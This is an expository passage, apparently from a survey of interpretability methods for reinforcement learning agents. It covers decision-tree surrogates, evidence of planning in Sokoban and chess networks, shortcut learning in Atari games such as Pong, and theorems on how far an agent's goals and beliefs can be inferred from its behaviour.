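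Together, these results make it unlikely that the cycles are mere confusion, and they required no access to the activations. The probes showed that plans were less accurate at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere, and that they improved faster during it, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. The score combines the share of predicted moves that were right with the share of actual moves that the probe found. Scores for the cycles and the comparison moments overlapped, so some cycles may still be accidental. Extra thinking also seems to prevent hasty pushes. On levels that the agent could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

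Suppose someone fits a decision tree to one of these episodes, in which the agent steps left, steps back right, then goes up and solves the level, making 30 moves in all. The board is the same before the first and third moves, but the agent goes left the first time and up the second time. A tree that sees only the current board must choose one of these moves, and either choice can agree with the agent on 29 of the 30 moves, or 97 percent. A tree that goes up solves the level without the pause, while one that goes left steps back and forth forever.

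Adding the previous board as an input fixes the mismatch. The tree can then have a rule such as "go up if you have just come back from the left, and otherwise go left". The tree now matches every move, but it treats the circle as something the agent has to complete. If the agent has to stand still for six steps first, the tree still sends it left, whereas the network usually skips the circle. Nothing in the tree corresponds to the plan that improved while the agent was walking.

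### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs traditionally plan by explicit search, trying out sequences of moves and evaluating the resulting positions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, combines such a search with a neural network that proposes moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not, because simple rules of thumb were least likely to solve these.

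The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the square that mattered most was often the one where the player's piece would land on the player's next turn, after the opponent's reply. Copying that square's activations in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

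One component of the network carries information from this future square back to the square of the current move. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's move after next with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

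These results show that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. The puzzles were selected to require this, and each test followed a single line of play, so Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares for one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the probe for that move was weak. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other positions. The network may therefore look ahead in some positions and not in others.

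A network can also look ahead and still not play the correct move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the readout from a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The network was still looking ahead on these puzzles, since Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results, with somewhat smaller intervention effects.

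Sandmann and colleagues traced the failures to later layers that favor safe moves. When they altered one of these layers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Someone watching only the games would have thought that the network could not see the sacrifices, and a surrogate fitted to its moves would have given the same impression. The result also shows a limit of mechanistic explanation, since finding a look-ahead mechanism was not enough to predict the move.

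### A network that imitates a planner

Guez and colleagues' question about a network that emulates a planner has become less hypothetical. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games, yielding 15.3 billion estimates. The trained network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without exploring continuations.

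The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization does not explain the result. A network can therefore play strong chess in new positions without an explicit search during the game.

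Jenner and colleagues consider it possible that the network looks ahead within its layers, because it resembles Leela's in design and strength. Ruoss and colleagues found that a version with 16 layers solved 81.3 percent of puzzles, while one with 2 layers and the same number of weights solved 54.7 percent. The improvement could come from more steps of look-ahead or from more complicated heuristics, since more layers leave room for both.

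One could test for planning with unfamiliar positions, assuming that a planner that knows the rules should still find good moves in them. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's moves. They removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and then tested the network on such positions. Its moves were legal in 97.2 percent of them but matched Stockfish's first choice in only 30.5 percent, compared with 56.3 percent for ordinary positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90.2 percent of its moves were legal and 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, it played worse than engines that search.

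So the network learned the rules more generally than it learned to play well. This is evidence against it having learned anything like Stockfish's search, which works from any legal position. It is weaker evidence against limited look-ahead, because a planner that relies on learned judgments of who is winning will also choose badly when those judgments are wrong, as they may well be on a board with 15 knights. Some of the drop is also due to the scoring, because matching Stockfish's first choice is harder when many moves are about equally good. On the shuffled starting positions, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7 percent of the time, but 88.8 percent of its moves were among Stockfish's top ten.

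### What a small, accurate tree would show

Suppose a decision tree with 40 tests matched 99 percent of a Sokoban agent's moves on levels that neither had seen before. The tree never forms a sequence of future moves, so this result would show that choosing almost all of these moves does not require planning. It would also undermine any argument that the agent must plan because it plays so well.

It would not show that the network doesn't plan, because a network can use a more elaborate method than the situation requires. Program B, for example, counts steps on the ring even where a one-test tree would be enough.

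A tree can show that planning is unnecessary only if it succeeds on new levels, using inputs that can be read directly off the board. If one of its inputs is the next push on the shortest solution, the tree can be tiny, but only because the program that computed that input has already done the planning. A tree fitted to a single level can likewise store the moves of a solution that the network computed.

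A small tree that passed this test would still be some evidence against planning. Training rewards results, and the DRC's circles suggest that it produces extra computation where the reward gained exceeds the reward lost to wasted steps. If a small tree could earn just as much reward, training would have been less likely to produce a planner. The evidence is weak, though, because a network that has to plan on difficult levels may run the same computation on easy ones, where a tree can match it. Failing to find a small tree is no stronger evidence that the network plans, because the network could combine thousands of heuristics that no small tree would reproduce.

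Experiments that change the environment can rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour. If closing a corridor ten squares away changes the agent's first move, the agent cannot be following a rule that tests only nearby squares, though it could be following one that tests that particular corridor. Even if researchers could recover a world model from the agent's policy, they would not know whether the agent uses it to compare possible futures before it acts. To argue that a network with a good small surrogate does not plan, they would have to examine it with the kinds of probes and interventions that detected plans in the DRC. Finding no plans would be some evidence that the network does not plan, although it might represent them in a form that those tests miss.

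## How surrogates and networks diverge in new situations

A surrogate gives an action for every possible state, including states unlike any in the recordings. Suppose a decision tree fires a lander's main engine whenever the craft falls faster than 1 meter per second, and the fastest recorded descent was 2 meters per second. The tree would also fire the main engine at 50 meters per second, although the recordings don't show what the network does at that speed. The network's weighted sums would then be far outside their usual range, and it might choose a different engine.

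Recordings of a network's actions cannot rule out that a surrogate decision tree will act differently from the network in unrecorded states. With four available actions and ten unrecorded states, more than a million policies agree in every recorded state and differ only in those ten. A simple rule that has held in thousands of states is still a reasonable guess for states close to them, but its reliability there depends on whether the network generalizes in the same way as the tree.

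A state can also be new to the surrogate without being new to the network. Early in training, a lander network spins and crashes constantly, so it may have learned to recover from spins that never appear in the recordings of its later, competent flights. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) defines a distilled model's familiar range by the data used to supervise it. Outside that range, the paper tests harder problems of the same kind separately from new combinations of familiar skills. For a lander, the first would be a faster fall than any in the recordings, and the second would be a recorded speed and a recorded tilt that never occur together in them.

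### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network in 98 percent of steps, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it gets through 100 steps without a single disagreement is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13 percent. On average, the first disagreement comes at step 50.

A surrogate tree's errors are rarely independent, because a tree that is wrong in one state tends to be wrong in similar ones. Suppose each episode has 100 steps. If one episode in ten contains 20 disagreements and the other nine contain none, average agreement is 98 percent, but 90 percent of episodes match throughout. Researchers could distinguish clustered errors from scattered ones by reporting the share of episodes without a disagreement alongside average agreement.

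A single disagreement may be harmless, since a lander that fires its left engine one step late is still in nearly the same place. But the 98 percent agreement was measured in states the network visited, and it may not hold in the states the surrogate reaches when it is in control. This is why DAgger collects data from those states.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* used a less demanding remedy on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers added random noise to the network's pushes while recording, which brought the pole close to falling, so the recordings included the network's recoveries. However, *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) warns that extra data of this kind can include states the network would never meet, which still affect the structure of the tree. A small tree has few tests,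 so using one for a rare recovery leaves fewer to describe ordinary behavior.

### A pole that never settles

The pole-balancing tree succeeded in every test and still behaved differently from its network. The controller pushes the cart with a force between −3 and 3. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the pole tilts more than about 0.209 radians (12 degrees) from vertical. The network kept the pole almost upright with small, smooth pushes. The tree kept it up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but the pole swung back and forth between two angles. (The paper puts these angles at about 0.5 radians on either side, which must be an error, since the episode would have ended long before that.)

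The pole swings under the surrogate because each leaf of the tree outputs one fixed force. As the pole approaches vertical, the network can reduce its push toward zero, while the tree keeps pushing equally hard until the pole crosses a threshold and another leaf pushes it back. The researchers note that such rapid switching could cause severe wear in a real machine.

None of this affects the reward, which is one point for each step the pole stays up. The tree's forces also closely matched the network's when both received the same recorded states. The difference appeared only when each controller ran by itself, because the tree then spent most of its time near two angles that the network seldom held. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation* evaluates its trees partly by whether they visit the same states as the network, which would have revealed the problem here.

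### House prices outside the fitted range

When an agent takes a sequence of actions, it is hard to separate bad extrapolation from accumulated error. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested extrapolation alone, using a network that predicts California house prices, where an error in one prediction cannot affect the next. Eshbaugh trained the network on homes in the middle 80 percent of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, and then tested both on the poorest and richest 10 percent. The surrogate's fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that it reproduces.

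| Homes | Surrogate's fit to the network | Network's error in price | Surrogate's error in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest group, the surrogate no longer described the network, although the network still predicted prices almost as well as before. In the highest group, the surrogate described the network as well as before, but the network's predictions had become much worse and were now less accurate than the surrogate's. A researcher who checked the fit only on expensive homes would have concluded that the surrogate extrapolates well, without learning that the network doesn't.

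The drop to 0.289 may come partly from how fit is measured. The measure compares the gap between the two models' predictions with the spread of the network's predictions, so a modest gap lowers the fit a lot if the network predicts similar prices for all the poorest homes. Reporting the average price gap as well would show whether the measure explains part of the drop.

### The shortcut in Pong

A well-documented case of a hidden difference in a reinforcement learning agent comes from Pong. In the Atari version, the built-in opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a short delay, so an agent can position its own paddle roughly correctly by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball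 and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of play.

Action agreement can reveal little about whether a network follows the ball or the opponent. The agent's paddle moves over a range of 156 pixels. When the ball and the opponent are three pixels apart in height, the two rules give different moves only if the agent's paddle is between them, which is about 2 percent of the range. If the paddle were equally likely to be anywhere, a tree that follows the ball would agree with a network that follows the opponent in 98 percent of states. A good player's paddle is usually close to the ball, so the actual agreement would be lower. But the extra disagreements would hardly change the score, since the paddle is 16 pixels tall and would hit the ball anyway.

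Researchers first studied Pong agents with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the screen around each point $(i,j)$ and measured how far the network's scores for the actions moved:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \big\rVert^2$$

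Here $I$ is the original screen, $I'_{ij}$ is the blurred one, and $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores. Their agent won more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming high. But the maps showed that, as the ball approached, blurring the ball or anything else except the agent's own paddle made little difference to the action scores. They inferred that the agent was carrying out a precise routine that worked because the game is predictable, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. They did not test this inference by changing the opponent.

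A saliency map shows only that a region matters, not how the network uses it. Delfosse and colleagues found that the ball and both paddles stood out in maps of other Pong agents, which is what one would expect from an agent that watches the ball and aims past the opponent. But the opponent's paddle would also stand out if the network used it to work out where the ball is, which it could do. Maps are more useful when the shortcut relies on a region that should not matter at all. Greydanus and colleagues built such a case by adding pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's next move, and they report that maps helped non-experts recognize agents that earned rewards for the wrong reasons.

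Delfosse and colleagues discovered the reliance on the opponent using a different kind of agent. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and uses these to choose an action. They trained a small network to choose the action and distilled it into a decision tree with VIPER. When they followed the tree's path in one state of Pong, the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

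This finding was about the object-based agent. The agent that plays Pong from pixels had different inputs and was trained separately, so the tree could only provide a hypothesis about it. Delfosse and colleagues tested the hypothesis by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. In the ordinary game, the object-based agent scored 17.2 and the pixel-based agent scored 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random moves. With the opponent hidden, both agents fell to the level of random moves.

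After being trained again without the opponent in its inputs, the object-based agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent. An agent therefore does not need to see the opponent to play well, and the original agents had failed because they had learned to rely on seeing it.

The pixel-based network might play badly with the opponent hidden just because the screen looks unfamiliar, since every screen during training had a paddle on the left. Freezing the opponent is a better test because every object is still visible and in an ordinary position, and only the combination is new. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) made the opponent stand still after each return until the agent had hit the ball back. A pixel-based agent's score dropped from 16.0 to −12.6. An agent trained on this version from the start scored 18.1, so the game can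 still be learned with a frozen opponent.

### Simplified versions of Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to 17 Atari games. They altered values in each game's memory to make one to four variants, most meant to be simpler than the original. For example, they stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. They then ran agents trained only on the original games on these variants.

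For comparison, the researchers recruited 160 people online and analyzed the results of 128. Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a variant for 15 minutes. The table gives some of the scores in the original games and their variants. DQN and PPO are standard training methods, and the IMPALA agent uses a more complex network.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
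|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing, player's color changed | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

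People improved in 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse in one, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Every type of agent did worse overall. IMPALA agents lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games, although they still averaged above human experts over all the variants. The other agents that play from pixels lost even more.

Agents that receive information about objects handled some changes better. A PPO agent that sees only the objects, with the background masked out, scored 12 in Pong with a frozen opponent, down from 18. Tree-based agents of the type that had exposed the Pong shortcut had the smallest overall drop, 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. Much of the advantage probably comes from the inputs, since a list of object positions stays the same when an object changes color. Blüml and colleagues compared the trees with other agents, not with the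 networks from which those trees came, so the results don't show that turning a network into a tree makes it more robust. Most changes to how the games work still lowered the object-based agents' performance.

A surrogate could also miss the effect of the color change in Boxing. A tree fitted to the PPO agent's moves, with the two boxers' positions as inputs, might predict those moves well in every ordinary match. The color change would not alter these inputs, so the tree would keep predicting a strong boxer's moves even though the network's average score fell from 99 to −1. More recordings of ordinary matches would not reveal this error, because the colors never vary in them.

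### Whether a drop in score proves a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do badly in a changed game just because it adapts poorly. They therefore simplified the games and tested the simplified versions on people. They argue that if people do at least as well in the variant, the task has not become harder, so an agent that fails must have learned to choose its actions for the wrong reasons.

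The comparison with human players is weaker than it looks. Everyone played the variant last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may come from learning, although the researchers note that fatigue could have had the opposite effect. Many participants also had little skill to begin with, so their performance could not fall much. In Pong they lost badly in both versions, and their scores in the ordinary game were about the same as the DQN agent's −15 against the frozen opponent. People also already know that a stopped car is safe to walk past. An agent that has never seen a stopped car may fail because it lacks that knowledge, even if it uses the cars' positions as the designers intended.

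Some variants remove the reward that the agent had learned to collect. In Kangaroo, the player can climb to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that scores only by punching monkeys gets zero when they are removed. This does not show that it relied on a misleading cue, because it was pursuing the reward it had received in training. In the earlier HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained a PPO agent directly on a version of Kangaroo without dangers, and it scored zero as well. That agent may simply never have found the long route to the baby.

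The evidence from Pong is stronger because it rests on more than the drop in score. The researchers named a specific cue before the test, agents could learn to play against the frozen opponent, and an object-based agent trained without the cue did not need it. But a low score shows only that the agent missed the ball, not where its paddle went. A sharper test would freeze the opponent at several heights and check whether the agent's paddle stops at the same heights. We would expect this if the agent follows the opponent, but not if it plays badly just because the game is unfamiliar.

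IMPALA passes with only a small drop, from 9 to 6, so it probably does not need the opponent to track the ball, although it plays the ordinary game worse than PPO does. Such differences are hard to see in ordinary play because every competent agent keeps its paddle near the ball. Claims about goals have the same problem. In the game CoinRun, for example, some agents run to the end of a level even when the coin is elsewhere.

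### Students that outperform their teachers

A distilled model can do better than its teacher in new situations. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this on ProcGen, a set of games whose levels a program generates. The researchers trained agents with PPO, recorded their play, and trained a fresh "student" network to match each agent's action probabilities in the recorded states. The gap between training and test performance was no larger for the students than for their teachers, and in many games the students scored significantly higher on new levels. The size of the effect varied a lot from game to game.

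The students in that experiment were networks, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about trees. It does show that copying a policy from recordings can remove something that harmed the policy in other situations. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report a similar case with a readable surrogate, in which mirrored rules sometimes raised the return of the network they came from.

If a student solves new levels that its teacher fails, anyone using the student to predict the teacher will be wrong on those levels. *Policy Distillation* (2015) tested teachers and students on Atari games from starting positions outside the agent's control, and treated high scores as a sign of good generalization. The scores are a fair measure of skill, but they don't show whether the student still plays like its teacher.

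### When the surrogate, the network or both fail

When a surrogate fails in a new situation where its network still performs well, the surrogate has left out something that matters there. The poorest homes in Eshbaugh's test are close to this case, since the linear surrogate no longer matched the network's predictions, which were still good. The failure doesn't show what is missing, which could be an input, a memory of earlier observations or a finer threshold. The surrogate may still describe the network well within its old range, and the test has found one limit of that range.

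The opposite result, in which the surrogate succeeds and the network fails, is more dangerous for anyone who relies on the surrogate. A tree that follows the ball would keep playing Pong well against a frozen opponent while the network it describes repeatedly missed. Before the test, anyone reading the tree would have found a sensible reason for every move. Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers similarly handled deep nesting better than the original. In such cases the network depends on something the surrogate lacks, and the surrogate's good performance hides this dependence.

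If both fail, the surrogate may have captured what the network depends on, but equal scores are poor evidence for this because the two can fail for different reasons. When the opponent disappeared, the object-based and pixel-based Pong agents both fell to the level of random play, which could mean that they shared a shortcut or that they failed for unrelated reasons. Comparing their actions would give better evidence. Suppose the ball is at height 150, the frozen opponent is at 100, and the agent's paddle is at 120. A rule that follows the ball moves the paddle toward 150, while one that follows the opponent moves it toward 100. If the surrogate and the network both follow the opponent here, and keep doing so as the three heights vary, the surrogate has probably identified the input that the network uses. It could still be wrong about how the network uses that input, since a table and a counting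 program can make the same mistakes when a goal moves.

Researchers can use the surrogates to plan such tests. For example, they could fit two decision trees to a Pong network's moves, one without the opponent's position and the other without the ball's. Both should match the recordings closely. The trees rarely disagree in ordinary play, but an experimenter can produce states where they do by freezing the opponent. The network's moves in those states would be strong evidence against at least one of the trees. If the moves match neither tree, the network is using something that both trees leave out.

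## What can be proved about inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

Several theorems address how much anyone could learn about an agent's goals and beliefs from complete knowledge of its behavior. They take the policy as given, so they apply equally to a network and to a surrogate that copies it exactly. They also assume, for example, that the agent acts optimally or understands its environment, which is often doubtful for a trained network.

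### Different rewards with the same optimal policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behavior and looks for a reward that the behavior would maximize. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe all the rewards that fit, assuming that the agent acts optimally in a known environment. Many rewards fit, a problem they call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb and doesn't show that the agent has the chosen reward.

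Another ambiguity is harder to notice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state. They then change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth when it comes one step later. They prove that this change, known as potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies the same.

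Suppose a robot moves between three rooms. In room 1 it can wait or go to room 2. In room 2 it can go back or go on to room 3, where the episode ends. It gets a reward of 1 for entering room 3, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. We then give room 2 a potential of 10 and the other rooms a potential of 0. In the table, the value of a move includes later rewards, assuming the robot makes the best choices from then on.

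| Move | Original reward | Amount added | New reward | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0.81 | −9.19 |
| Room 2 to room 3 | 1 | −10 | −9 | 1.00 | −9.00 |

The robot's best move in each room is the same as before, even though anyone who saw only the new rewards would think that it likes room 2 and dislikes room 3. In room 2, the potential lowers the value of both moves by 10, so going on is still better by 0.19. The robot also can't gain extra reward by going back and forth, because it gets 9 for entering room 2 and loses 10 one step later, a loss worth 9 after discounting.

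Potential shaping does no harm if the aim is to predict the agent, since the two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with these states and this discount factor. Rewards for moves that the environment doesn't allow are a bigger problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such rewards can take any value without affecting behavior. Suppose someone modifies the robot so that it can also wait in room 2. Under the original reward function, waiting has a reward of 0 and the robot still goes on to room 3. Another reward function might match the "new reward" column for the four old moves and give 0 for waiting in room 2. It fits the robot's earlier behavior, but it predicts that the modified robot will stay in room 2 forever, since 0 is better than −9.

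Recording an agent's action probabilities instead of only its top choices can remove some of these ambiguities, even though more recordings of the same kind from the same environment do not. In many models, an agent takes better actions with higher probability, according to a known formula, instead of always taking the best one. Its action probabilities then show how much better it rates one action than another, and a zero reward fits only an agent that acts completely at random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two kinds of change to the reward remain possible in this case, which are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. A surrogate fitted to a network's action probabilities can therefore preserve evidence about reward that one fitted to its top choices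 would lose, if the network's probabilities follow the formula.

### When the agent's competence is unknown

People often fail in systematic ways to do what is best for them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes an agent by two unknowns, a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, where a planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer who knows the agent's complete policy $\pi$ looks for pairs that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward belongs to at least one of these pairs, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$.

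One of the alternatives reverses the goal. If $p$ maximizes the reward it receives, let $-p$ be the planner that minimizes it. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

so the two pairs act alike. The robot that walks to room 3 may be good at getting a reward of 1, or it may be trying to avoid a penalty of 1 and getting every decision exactly wrong.

The first account is only slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs an account, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. The simplest accounts also include empty ones. Instead of saying that program B on the ring seeks its goal, one could say that it receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what program B would do. This empty account takes the text of program B and a few more lines. Any other account must also contain enough information to generate the same actions, so it can't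 be shorter by more than a few lines. The argument holds only for a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language that makes any chosen account short.

They also conjecture that the account people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones, because a full description of human biases would require many details. This argument is less convincing for a small network that plays one game.

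The observer in this argument can already predict everything the agent will do. A maximizer of $R$ and a minimizer of $-R$ make the same choices in every new environment, which is why MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a goal and its opposite the same score. The ambiguity may not matter much to someone who agrees with Dennett that having a goal means being predictable in terms of it, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the agent achieve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, no policy for the helper can guarantee less than half of the worst possible loss.

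They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that these can't come from the behavior itself. A trained network's history provides some support for such an assumption. Training strengthened whatever earned reward, so a network that is good at its task is more plausibly pursuing something related to the reward competently than pursuing the opposite and consistently failing. But many goals are related to the reward, and the training history doesn't show which of them the network learned.

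### Choosing the environments

An observer can learn much more by watching the same agent in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes a shortest route to square $x$ of a maze. The agent might value only $x$, or it might also value another square, $y$, a little. Watching it in a maze with different walls can show that it does value $y$. A third maze can show that it prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away.

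Their main theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, that its reward depends only on its state, and that the observer can choose any transition probabilities and see the full policy. The observer then proceeds like this:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which state it values at least as much. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best.
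2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$.
4. Adjust $\alpha$ up or down, halving the range each time, until the agent is about indifferent.

Suppose that a third state is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst state's reward is 0 and the best state's is 1. The agent takes the gamble when $\alpha = 0.5$, because the gamble is worth 0.5, and stays when $\alpha = 0.75$, because the gamble is worth only 0.25. After these two experiments, the observer knows that the third state is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. Each experiment can test all the states at once, so 1,000 states need only about 30 experiments for an accuracy of 0.001.

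Two ambiguities remain even then. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere also still fits the behaviour, since an indifferent agent might happen to act this way. Potential shaping is no longer a problem because it would make the reward depend on two states at once. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) also allow rewards to depend on actions, for agents whose choices are random in a known way. They show that observing the agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward inferred from sufficiently varied environments can work in new ones even when it isn't completely identified.

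Real observers can't rearrange an environment at will, so Amin and Singh also tested mazes where they could only add or remove walls. One square out of 100 gave a reward of 10, five gave 1, and the rest gave nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it misjudged most. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible worked well.

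These results don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Amin and Singh assume that the agent plans optimally, while Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner open. Optimal planning is a strong assumption for a trained network, because a network with fixed weights responds to a change only if it can observe it. If someone secretly swaps the robot's two controls in room 2, the robot keeps choosing the control that used to take it to room 3, which now takes it back to room 1. An observer who assumes that the robot acts optimally would conclude that it prefers walking back and forth. Even visible changes can make an agent incompetent, as happened in the simplified Atari games. Before inferring a goal from behavior in a new environment, researchers therefore need evidence that the network can still act effectively there.

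### Two internal models that fit the same observations

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, instead examine the case where the observer knows what the agent is maximizing but not what it believes. They represent its beliefs by a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. They claim only that the agent acts as if it used such equations, not that it contains them.

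Their main assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for every observed variable after every decision it could make there:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

A grounded agent knows what its own decisions lead to in the familiar environment, but it may still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed another variable.

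Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make good outcomes as common as possible. The outcome also depends on whether the patient's blood pressure is high or low, and on which of five equally common types the patient belongs to, which the AI can't see. Then doctors start giving all patients a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Each cell of the table gives the outcome under A, then the outcome under B.

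| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Before the second drug, both models | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | bad / good | bad / good | bad / good |
| 2 | low | bad / good | bad / bad | good / bad |
| 3 | low | good / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| 4 | high | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| 5 | low | bad / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
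| Good outcomes | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models match everything the observer has seen, and the AI prescribes B under both. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, an AI with model 1 keeps prescribing B, and one with model 2 switches to A. The models must agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high anyway, but the observations contain no information about how the other three types would respond.

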